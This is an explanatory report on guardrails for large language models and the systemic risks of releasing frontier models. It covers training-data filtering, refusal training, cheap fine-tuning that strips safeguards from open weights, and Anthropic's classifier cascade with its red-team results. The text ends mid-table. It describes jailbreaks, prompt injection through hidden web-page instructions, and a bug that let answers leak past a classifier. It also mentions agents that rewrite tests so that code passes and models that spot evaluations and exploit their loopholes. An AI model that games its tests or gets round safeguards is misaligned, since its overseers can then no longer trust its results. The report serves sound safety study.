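# Guardrails on large language models and the systemic risks of releasing frontier models

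## What is released, what protects it, and what "systemic risk" means

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to produce text, such as answers, summaries or computer code. The well-known ones are general-purpose models, meaning that one program can do many different jobs. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek build these models and offer them to the public. They also add safeguards, or guardrails, which are meant to stop a model from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. Many organisations now depend on a small number of models, so harm that starts with one model may spread. This danger is usually called systemic risk, although the term has rather different meanings in EU law and financial regulation.

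### From the developer to the user

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments initiated and more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes the stages in which developers build a general-purpose model. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces the weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In post-training, developers adjust the weights by rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they do not. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations do it and many use somebody else's system.

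The public rarely uses a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Anyone who obtains a model's weights also gets the safeguards built into them, but not those in the surrounding system, such as content filters.

An insurer might use a chatbot to answer customers' questions about claims. When a customer types a question on the insurer's website, the insurer's software adds its own instructions and sends the whole text to a cloud service through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's. The cloud service runs the model on its own machines under an agreement with the model's developer. The answer comes back the same way, and the customer may never learn which model wrote it.

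The insurer here is a deployer, an organisation that builds a developer's model into its own product or work. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, splits this role in two. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a "downstream provider" integrates a model into an AI system, and a "deployer" uses such a system under its own authority. If a software firm builds the chatbot and the insurer runs it, the firm is the downstream provider and the insurer is the deployer. The model's developer is a "provider".

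No one in this chain sees all of it. The developer knows the model but not the insurer's customers, and the insurer cannot change the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues note that such actors share little information, which makes it hard to tell which risks are most likely or most serious. One model's shortcomings could also reach thousands of downstream systems worldwide, as Pegah Maham and Sabrina Küspert warned in *Governing General Purpose AI*, a Stiftung Neue Verantwortung policy brief written while the EU was still negotiating the Act.

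A developer can also publish the weights, which lets anyone download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Researchers can then study the model, small organisations can adapt it to neglected languages, and a hospital can use it without sending patient data to anyone. But the developer can't recall the copies or see how people use them. Between full secrecy and full openness, a developer can offer the model only through its own app, open an API to other companies' software, or let customers retrain the model for their own purposes without handing over the weights.

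Open models have also stayed close behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, puts the gap at four to eight months, citing external data. If the gap stays that short, safeguards on a closed frontier model mostly delay misuse, because within a year or so people will be able to download a model about as capable and run it without those safeguards.

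### Where a safeguard can sit

Developers and deployers can intervene at six places.

- In the training data, developers remove dangerous material, such as some virology papers, before the model can learn from it.
- In the model's trained behaviour, developers use post-training to make the model refuse harmful requests.
- At the input and the output, classifiers (smaller automated systems that label text as allowed or not) screen what users send and what the model answers.
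- At the account, developers check who their customers are, restrict what some of them can use, and shut out those who break the rules.
- At the tools, deployers limit what an agent can touch, an agent being a model that acts over many steps through a browser, a terminal or email.
- After the fact, staff and automated monitors search records of use for signs of abuse that nobody caught at the time.

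An open-weights download includes only the data and the trained behaviour. Whoever runs the model decides everything else, and can also retrain it to undo its refusals.

Each of these measures fails some of the time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has studied more than 30 frontier systems, reports that it found vulnerabilities in every system whose safeguards it tested. Developers respond by stacking independent safeguards, so that when one fails another can still prevent the harm. Bengio and colleagues compare this strategy, called "defence in depth", to the control of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together achieve what none of them achieves alone. Their version extends well beyond the model to include, for instance, controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack.

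The benefit of layering in that definition depends mostly on the safeguards being independent. Suppose that each of three safeguards misses one harmful request in ten. If their misses are independent, one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same requests, one in ten still gets through, and two of the layers add nothing. Real safeguards probably fall somewhere between these cases, so a developer who wants to claim the benefit of layering has to test the layers together rather than multiply their separate failure rates.

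Adding layers of safeguards also increases false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. If each of three safeguards wrongly blocks one harmless request in a hundred, and again the errors are unrelated, the three together block almost three in a hundred. At that rate, a service with millions of users would turn many people away.

Some false positives come from poor classifiers, and better ones will remove them. Others are harder to avoid because much knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about the key weaknesses of national plans against biological threats. A public health official and someone planning an attack could ask this in exactly the same words. A safeguard that checks only the text must treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. To do better, the developer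 needs to know something about who is asking, which is a good part of the case for account-level safeguards.

### Misuse, misalignment and plain failure

Harm from a model can start with a person, the model's own behavior, or an ordinary fault, and different safeguards help in each case.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm. Criminals already use models for scams, blackmail and malicious software. The most serious worry is that models could help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because the developers could not rule this out. To get past safeguards, a person needs a jailbreak, which is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Refusal training, classifiers and account checks are mainly defences against misuse.

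Misalignment means that a model pursues goals or takes actions that its developer and user did not intend. This can happen even when the user asks for something ordinary. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. Account checks do not help because there is no ill-intentioned customer to find. Protection has to come from training, limits on the agent's tools and monitoring of its actions. Misalignment can also make the evidence a developer relies on before release unreliable. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

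In a plain failure, the model invents a fact, writes faulty code or gives misleading advice, or the service stops. Nobody intends harm, and the model is not pursuing an unintended goal. An outage can be the worst of these failures for an organisation that has reorganised its work around the model, though it is the mildest for someone drafting a letter.

Prompt injection does not fit neatly under any one of these headings. An attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. As in misuse, someone is acting maliciously, but that person is not the customer, who has done nothing wrong and may be the victim. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists this indirect form of prompt injection among the security risks that set AI apart from other software.

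Bengio and colleagues instead group misalignment and plain failure as "malfunctions" and add systemic risks as a separate category, as Maham and Küspert had done before them. For the study of safeguards, it is more useful to treat systemic risk as a separate dimension, because misuse, misalignment and failure describe what starts a harm, while "systemic" describes how far it spreads. A jailbreak, a misbehaving agent or an outage can each stay local or spread widely.

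### Two meanings of systemic risk

Broadly, systemic risk is the risk of harm that spreads across many organisations or a whole society. The EU's AI Act defines it more narrowly, in Article 3(65), as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the frontier advances. In a set of questions and answers, the European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as "risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced" models at any given time.

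Because capability is hard to measure, the Act also uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. Under *Article 51*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took a total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A chip performing 10^15 of them per second would take about 317 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 such chips would take less than twelve days.

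Training compute measures the effort that went into a model, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. It also excludes computation at the time of use, which, along with post-training, has increasingly driven recent gains in capability, according to Bengio and colleagues. The legislators evidently expected the threshold to become outdated. The European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, an explanatory paragraph at the head of the Act, describes it as an initial threshold that should change with technology and be supplemented with benchmarks.

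A developer may rebut the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its high capabilities, as EY (2025) explains, and the Commission may designate a model that the threshold misses. People who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed this part of the law would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties that come with the classification since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

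Financial regulators had long used "systemic risk" in a different sense. The International Association of Deposit Insurers' glossary entry *Systemic Risk* defines it as a risk of disruption to financial services that arises when all or part of the financial system is impaired and that could seriously damage the real economy. Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance* traces this definition to a report that the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote for the G20 governments. EU law uses the phrase in both senses. The Banque centrale du Luxembourg's *Main concepts* takes a very similar financial definition from the regulations that set up the European Systemic Risk Board.

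The financial definition of systemic risk depends on who relies on whom, not on capability. *Systemic Risk and the Financial System*, a book chapter, discusses a "domino" model and a "tsunami" model. The first suits a crisis in which one bank's default brings down the banks that lent to it, and the second suits one in which a single shock hits all of them at once. A supplier that isn't a bank can also cause such a shock. The Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Systemic third-party dependency* gives the Financial Stability Board's term for this, which applies when a service provider's failure could threaten financial stability, for instance because many firms rely on it for important services. An AI company could fit that description. Its failure would then lead to a correlated failure, in which many organisations fail together because of a shared cause.

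A model can raise one of these risks without the other. Suppose a thousand clinics use a cheap, old model, well below the compute threshold, to book appointments, and a hundred banks use it to sort payment queries. It could not help anyone to build a weapon, but a bad update that broke it would disrupt all of these organisations at once. That makes it systemic in the regulators' sense, at least as far as the banks are concerned. Now suppose a developer sells a new frontier model to fifty vetted laboratories. An outage would set the laboratories back a day and affect hardly anyone else, but one successful jailbreak in the wrong hands could contribute to a catastrophe, so the model is systemic in the Act's sense.

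The law separates the two less clearly than the example does. Under *Recital 111*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the EU market. Article 51 likewise lets the Commission designate a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the most capable ones. On that reading, the Commission could designate the clinics' model. But Article 3(65) explicitly ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and the Code's safety-chapter drafters regard that tie as the core of the definition. It is therefore somewhat unclear how far the Act covers a model that is widely used but lacks high-impact capabilities.

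The remedies differ as well. Refusal training and classifiers make the laboratories' model less likely to help an attacker, but they don't help a clinic whose booking system has stopped. The clinic needs a second supplier or staff who can take bookings by hand, neither of which would hinder an attacker. Safeguards can even add to the clinic's problem. If a classifier screens every request to a widely used model, a faulty update to the classifier could block harmless requests for all users at once.

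## Safeguards trained into the model, and what is left of them when the weights are public

Filtering the training data and training the model to refuse are the only safeguards that stay with a model when a developer publishes its weights, because both shape those weights.

### Filtering the training data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot quantified the effect of removing training data. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it intended to publish, it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at attacking software. Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that Moonshot traced this to security material scattered through the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards good results. Moonshot removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the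 resulting model with a version trained without the cuts.

The comparison used Moonshot's own test, in which a model has to write working exploits (programs that use a flaw to take control of software) for recently disclosed flaws in products such as the Linux kernel. The version that kept the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores of 33.3% for the predecessor, K3, and 85.7% for a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Without the cuts, the new model would have gained about 57 percentage points on K3, and filtering the data reduced that gain by fewer than ten points.

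Hacking ability is probably hard to filter out because it draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot also applied the filter late. On its Kimi site, it describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so whatever K3 learned about security in pre-training presumably survived. The figures can't show how much each factor mattered.

Researchers who train a model from scratch can filter its training data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The models had the same design and processed the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), but some were trained on data from which the researchers had removed biology documents that might be relevant to weapons. The strictest filter removed every document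 containing at least two terms from a specialist word list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The researchers tested what the models knew with multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. Such tests are easy to game, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this one, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated knowledge.

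Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models with and without them. Filtering lowered the score on harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only points above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 to 5.8. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about more capable models. When the researchers added a second classifier that had done best on artificial test documents, the filtered model's harmful knowledge rose slightly. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

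Removing whole documents also throws away the harmless text in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to do anything dangerous. The largest token-filtered model was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent reduction was only about thirtyfold. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging, but Kimi K3 is more than a thousand times larger than the largest model tested.

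A filter applies to everybody who uses the model, including virologists with a good reason to ask. Training a separate model for each kind of user would solve this but costs too much. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model with a small extra module for each sensitive field, trained so that what it learned from that field's text went largely into the module. Switching a module off removes most of the model's ability in that field. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, a single training run came close to matching five separately filtered models. A developer could presumably keep the virology module for vetted customers and leave it out of a public download.

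Filtering a model's training data does not control what the model can do with information it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. An agent that can search the web may therefore recover much of what a filter removed. They point out that a person could have done the same search, so the model probably adds little. This argument is fairly convincing for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires finding and combining many facts.

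Filtering also seems to work better on some kinds of harm than on others. Earlier attempts to make models less abusive by removing toxic text had mixed results, and sometimes made the models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a developer can remove it, whereas a tendency to be rude or compliant can arise from almost any text. Hacking may fall between the two, because it needs some specialist facts but also a lot of ordinary programming. Moonshot's modest result fits this idea, though one company's in-house test can't establish it.

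Outsiders rarely learn what a company has filtered. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weight model mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training. Moonshot's with-and-without comparison is therefore unusual, though its result was unimpressive.

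### Training the model to refuse

After pre-training, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers change this partly by training it on examples. They collect requests, write a suitable answer to each (a refusal for some, ordinary help for the rest), and adjust the weights until the model tends to answer in the same way. Rathi and Radford did this on a small scale. They trained their models to refuse medical questions in one sentence and answer everyday requests normally, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

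The experiment also addressed the worry that a model might need to understand a dangerous subject in order to recognise and refuse it. The models trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse everyday requests noticeably more. But models trained without whole medical documents refused everyday requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that the token-filtered models were learning to separate familiar from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging harm.

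Examples can't cover every request, so developers also train models on graded answers. The model writes several answers to a request, human reviewers or another model score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This also changes how the model answers requests that nobody graded, though not always in the way the developer hoped. For example, a model rewarded for refusing questions about poisons may start refusing questions about weedkiller.

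A developer can train a model to recall written safety rules and apply them without being prompted. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. The developer writes a policy, shows it to a model that can reason step by step before answering, and asks it to work out which rules apply to a request. A grader selects the cases in which both the reasoning and the answer follow the policy, and the developer trains the model on those cases with the policy text removed. This should help with unfamiliar requests, because the model can reason from the rules as well as from similar earlier cases. It also lets an attacker argue that the rules permit a harmful request, for example by claiming to do safety research when the policy allows help with it.

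In "safe completion" training, the grader penalises harmful content in the model's answer and otherwise rewards usefulness, whatever the request looked like. Ordinary refusal training instead teaches the model to decide whether a request is acceptable and then either help or decline. For the earlier question about the weaknesses of national plans against biological threats, a model trained only to accept or refuse has to guess who is asking. A model trained for safe completion can give an official and an attacker the same answer, discussing slow reporting and thin stockpiles but leaving out anything that would help someone exploit them, so a wrong guess about the asker matters less. The weakness of safe completion is that several harmless partial answers may add up to something harmful.

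OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at completing unsafe requests safely and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

### What a refusal percentage leaves out

OpenAI also reports, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a fivefold reduction.

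The 91.5% refusal rate is an average over requests, but an attacker cares whether any attempt eventually works. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of avoiding a refusal, twenty attempts would give about an 83% chance of avoiding it at least once. Real attempts are not independent. Some jailbreaks may fail every time and others may nearly always work, and the average could still be 91.5%, so it can't rule out a universal jailbreak, one technique that works across a whole class of forbidden requests.

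The figure also depends on which jailbreaks OpenAI chose for the test, since a set of mostly known techniques would produce a higher score than a set of new ones. An attacker who avoids a refusal doesn't necessarily get anything useful, because the answer might be wrong or vague. And a model that refused everything would score 100%, so the score means little without a matching figure for harmless requests. It is most useful for comparing two models on the same test. OpenAI treats refusal as one of several layers, backed by classifiers and later investigation.

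OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk, including some dual-use requests that the model would answer for others. This partly solves the problem that text alone doesn't show who is asking. But it depends on OpenAI monitoring accounts and passing its assessments to the model. If somebody published the weights of such a model, whoever ran a copy would decide whether to apply the stricter boundary.

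### What happens to these safeguards in an open model

A developer can publish a classifier beside an open model, but users can leave it switched off. Safeguards trained into the model are harder to avoid, but they are weaker than they look because anyone with the weights can continue the training. This is called fine-tuning, and developers and customers routinely use it to adapt a model to a particular job. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work as showing that a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning can undo refusal training at negligible cost. One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier research, is that post-training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model.

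Fine-tuning can remove safeguards even when nobody intends it to. Circuit breaking is a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models protected by this method on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection quickly wore off. A hospital or bank that adapts an open model to its own documents could remove the model's safeguards by accident, and it would have to repeat the safety tests to find out.

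Researchers working on tamper resistance try to make safeguards harder to remove. Filtering the training data has worked best so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia made no difference to them. Adding circuit breaking gave other protection, such as stopping the model from using a dangerous passage in its prompt. None of the combinations tested withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

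Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained against the unwanted subject during pre-training. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with about one billion parameters, restoring the lost performance took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, about twenty times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. That is still only about 0.01% of the number of tokens used in pre-training.

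Undoing a training-data filter costs little money. Maiwald and colleagues worked with protein models, which learn from protein sequences much as a language model learns from sentences, and whose developers usually publish the weights. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Restoring the lost ability in the largest model, which has three billion parameters, cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

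Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the real bottleneck. The question set they used and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and those were deliberately harmless. Dangerous material would be harder to find, and it would take an expert to recognise it. This is a reasonable argument that filtering would stop a novice. It is less reassuring about a state laboratory, or about a novice who waits for someone else to restore the model and publish the result.

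### A release that nobody can take back

When OpenAI finds a new jailbreak in a model it hosts, it can retrain the model, adjust a classifier or suspend the service, and every user gets the change. Moonshot can only publish a corrected version of Kimi and hope that people switch. The old copies will keep working on machines it does not control, and people who want to exploit the flaw have the least reason to update. Taking down the download page would not disable those copies either. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute describes the growing cyber abilities of open models as creating "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

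The risk of publishing a model's weights also depends on methods that do not exist yet. Better fine-tuning, better search tools and cheaper chips will make an old model more useful to an attacker, while its safeguards stay as they were at release. It would be prudent to judge an open-weight model by what it could do with its refusals removed and its missing knowledge at least partly restored.

Kimi K3 shows how quickly that judgement can go out of date. UK and US government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed. Its limited skill offered some protection then. It took full control of the target in none of 41 browser-related tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. The US body NIST cautions that the estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is less certain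 than the others because it rests on this one benchmark. K3 came out in July, and by October its successor had raised the score on Moonshot's own exploit test from 33.3% to 81%.

One good argument for publishing the weights anyway is that outside researchers can then scrutinize the model without asking permission, whereas with a hosted model they get only the access the company allows. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models to allow this scrutiny.

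Open weights also make users less dependent on one supplier. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights are public, other companies can host the model, so a customer can move when one host has an outage or raises its prices. Few organisations could run a model of nearly three trillion parameters on their own machines, but a choice of several hosts still protects against the correlated failures a single supplier can cause.

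According to Maier, Moonshot argues that open models help people who maintain old software that seldom gets a security review, and that such abilities should spread gradually. Defenders would benefit, but this argument is in some tension with the filter. Data that teaches a model to exploit flaws also helps it find and demonstrate them, so the 9.5 points Moonshot removed were a loss to defenders too.

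The company's main justification is that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been available for at least three months, and so does not extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. The general pattern supports the claim that it lags. In an analysis quoted by Import AI (2026), a newsletter, the UK AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. But a closed model with the same skill comes with classifiers, account checks and a company that can cut users off. An attacker stopped by those safeguards can download an open model instead, so an open model can add to the danger without being the most capable one available. How much it adds depends on how well the safeguards around closed models work.

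## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A developer that runs its model on its own machines can check every request and answer with a classifier that users cannot switch off. Anthropic has described one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, in two research papers. The first version came out in early 2025, and a second version, which needs far less computing power, followed in January 2026.

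Anthropic designed both versions mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) argues that a novice trying to make a weapon needs correct, detailed help with many separate steps and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is therefore of little use to them. In the paper's simplified model, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. At that rate, the chance of getting every answer for a process that required ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The paper offers the model only as an illustration, since it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. A real attacker could also fill some gaps from other sources.

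### From written rules to a blocked answer

The process starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules might permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The rules about permitted content are meant to limit false positives, because without them a classifier could learn to flag anything that mentions chemicals.

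Anthropic then had a language model without refusal training write requests under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. It discarded accidental refusals and created more examples by translating the rest, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also added new model-written attacks and harmless material from contractors. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real cases.

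With this material Anthropic trained two adapted language models as classifiers. The input classifier checked the whole request. After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer as soon as the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore read the answer as it was being written. But the system could not reverse a decision to stop, so a single mistaken estimate above the threshold was enough to cut off a harmless answer. Anthropic therefore gradually changed the training to judge the classifier by its highest estimate so far instead of its latest one.

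### How the first version held up

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that put robustness ahead of convenience. In a bug bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of a model without safeguards. Nobody got all ten answers with one jailbreak, despite a reward of up to $15,000. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product.

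The researchers also reran a random tenth of the participants' queries against different combinations of safeguards. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and refusal training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%, so most of the reduction on these attacks came from the classifiers.

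Anthropic next built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and many more rules about harmless content. Anthropic generated 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with classifiers. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

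In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A 4.4% success rate on synthetic attacks therefore did not guarantee that the classifiers would stop a determined person. The demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

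During the earlier bounty programme, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a software fault outside the classifiers. The fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

### Judging the request and the answer together

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier to screen the request and another to screen the answer, so neither examined the whole exchange. An answer such as "Warm the second one gently, then stir in the first" could come from a fudge recipe or from instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and only the request shows which. A request can also look harmless until the model starts to answer it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit both gaps.

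Such attacks often make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference is a bad sign because it suggests that attackers could find a method that harms the answers less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with one "exchange classifier". It checks the request first, then rechecks the answer so far, together with the request, after each small batch of tokens. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often per attempt as in the older design. Only one jailbreak got all eight target answers, and it took 100 hours to develop. Red-teamers had found four such jailbreaks for the older design, in an average of 27 hours each. However, the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because a larger model had to process every answer.

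### A cheap check before an expensive one

To save money, the researchers arranged the classifiers in a cascade. A cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate and expensive classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it escalates exchanges rather than blocking them. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, in which the first stage checks only whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as biology.

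In the final version the first stage is an activation probe, which is a very cheap classifier that uses the protected model's internal activity instead of its text. As the model processes each token, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that carry intermediate results from one layer of the model to the next. The probe turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at the current token, and w is a list with one weight for each activation. To compute w·h, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights so that activations typical of harmful exchanges raise the total. The number b, also set in training, moves all the scores up or down. The result of w·h + b is the "logit", which can be any number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z) for a logit z, converts it to the range from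 0 to 1, so that a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.95 and −3 becomes 0.05.

The probe adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the amount for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. At one multiplication and one addition per activation, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

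Training the probe was harder because the labels applied to whole exchanges, while the probe had to score every token. A harmful conversation and a harmless one might begin with the same sentences, and ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing harmful had happened yet. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged the logits over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not set off an alarm. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

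If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to that separate classifier, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or a score of about 0.33. Whether the system blocks the exchange depends on the final threshold, which Anthropic can move to catch more harmful requests, though this also produces more false positives. Combining the logits works better than using either one alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two separate text classifiers gave more similar results, so pairing them helped less.

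### What the cascade saves

Let c1 be the cost of running the probe on one exchange and c2 the cost of running the separate classifier. In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, which gives

expected cost per exchange = c1 + 0.055 × c2

Since c1 is close to zero, the cascade uses about 5.5% as much compute as sending everything to the classifier, a reduction of about 18 times. Cunningham and colleagues report a total reduction of more than 40 times compared with the original exchange classifier. The remaining factor of two to three presumably comes from the newer classifier, which uses less compute, and from more efficient software.

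An intermediate version used a small language model instead of a probe as its first stage. That model used about a third as much computation as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the expected computation was 0.33 × c2 + 0.10 × c2, or 0.43 × c2, where c2 is the second stage's computation. The first stage accounted for more than three-quarters of this total, and replacing it with a probe removed nearly all of that share. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the extra computation for the final system at about 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

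### How strong the red-team evidence is

The table gives results for the four designs Cunningham and colleagues compared. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an undefended model's.

| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
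|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
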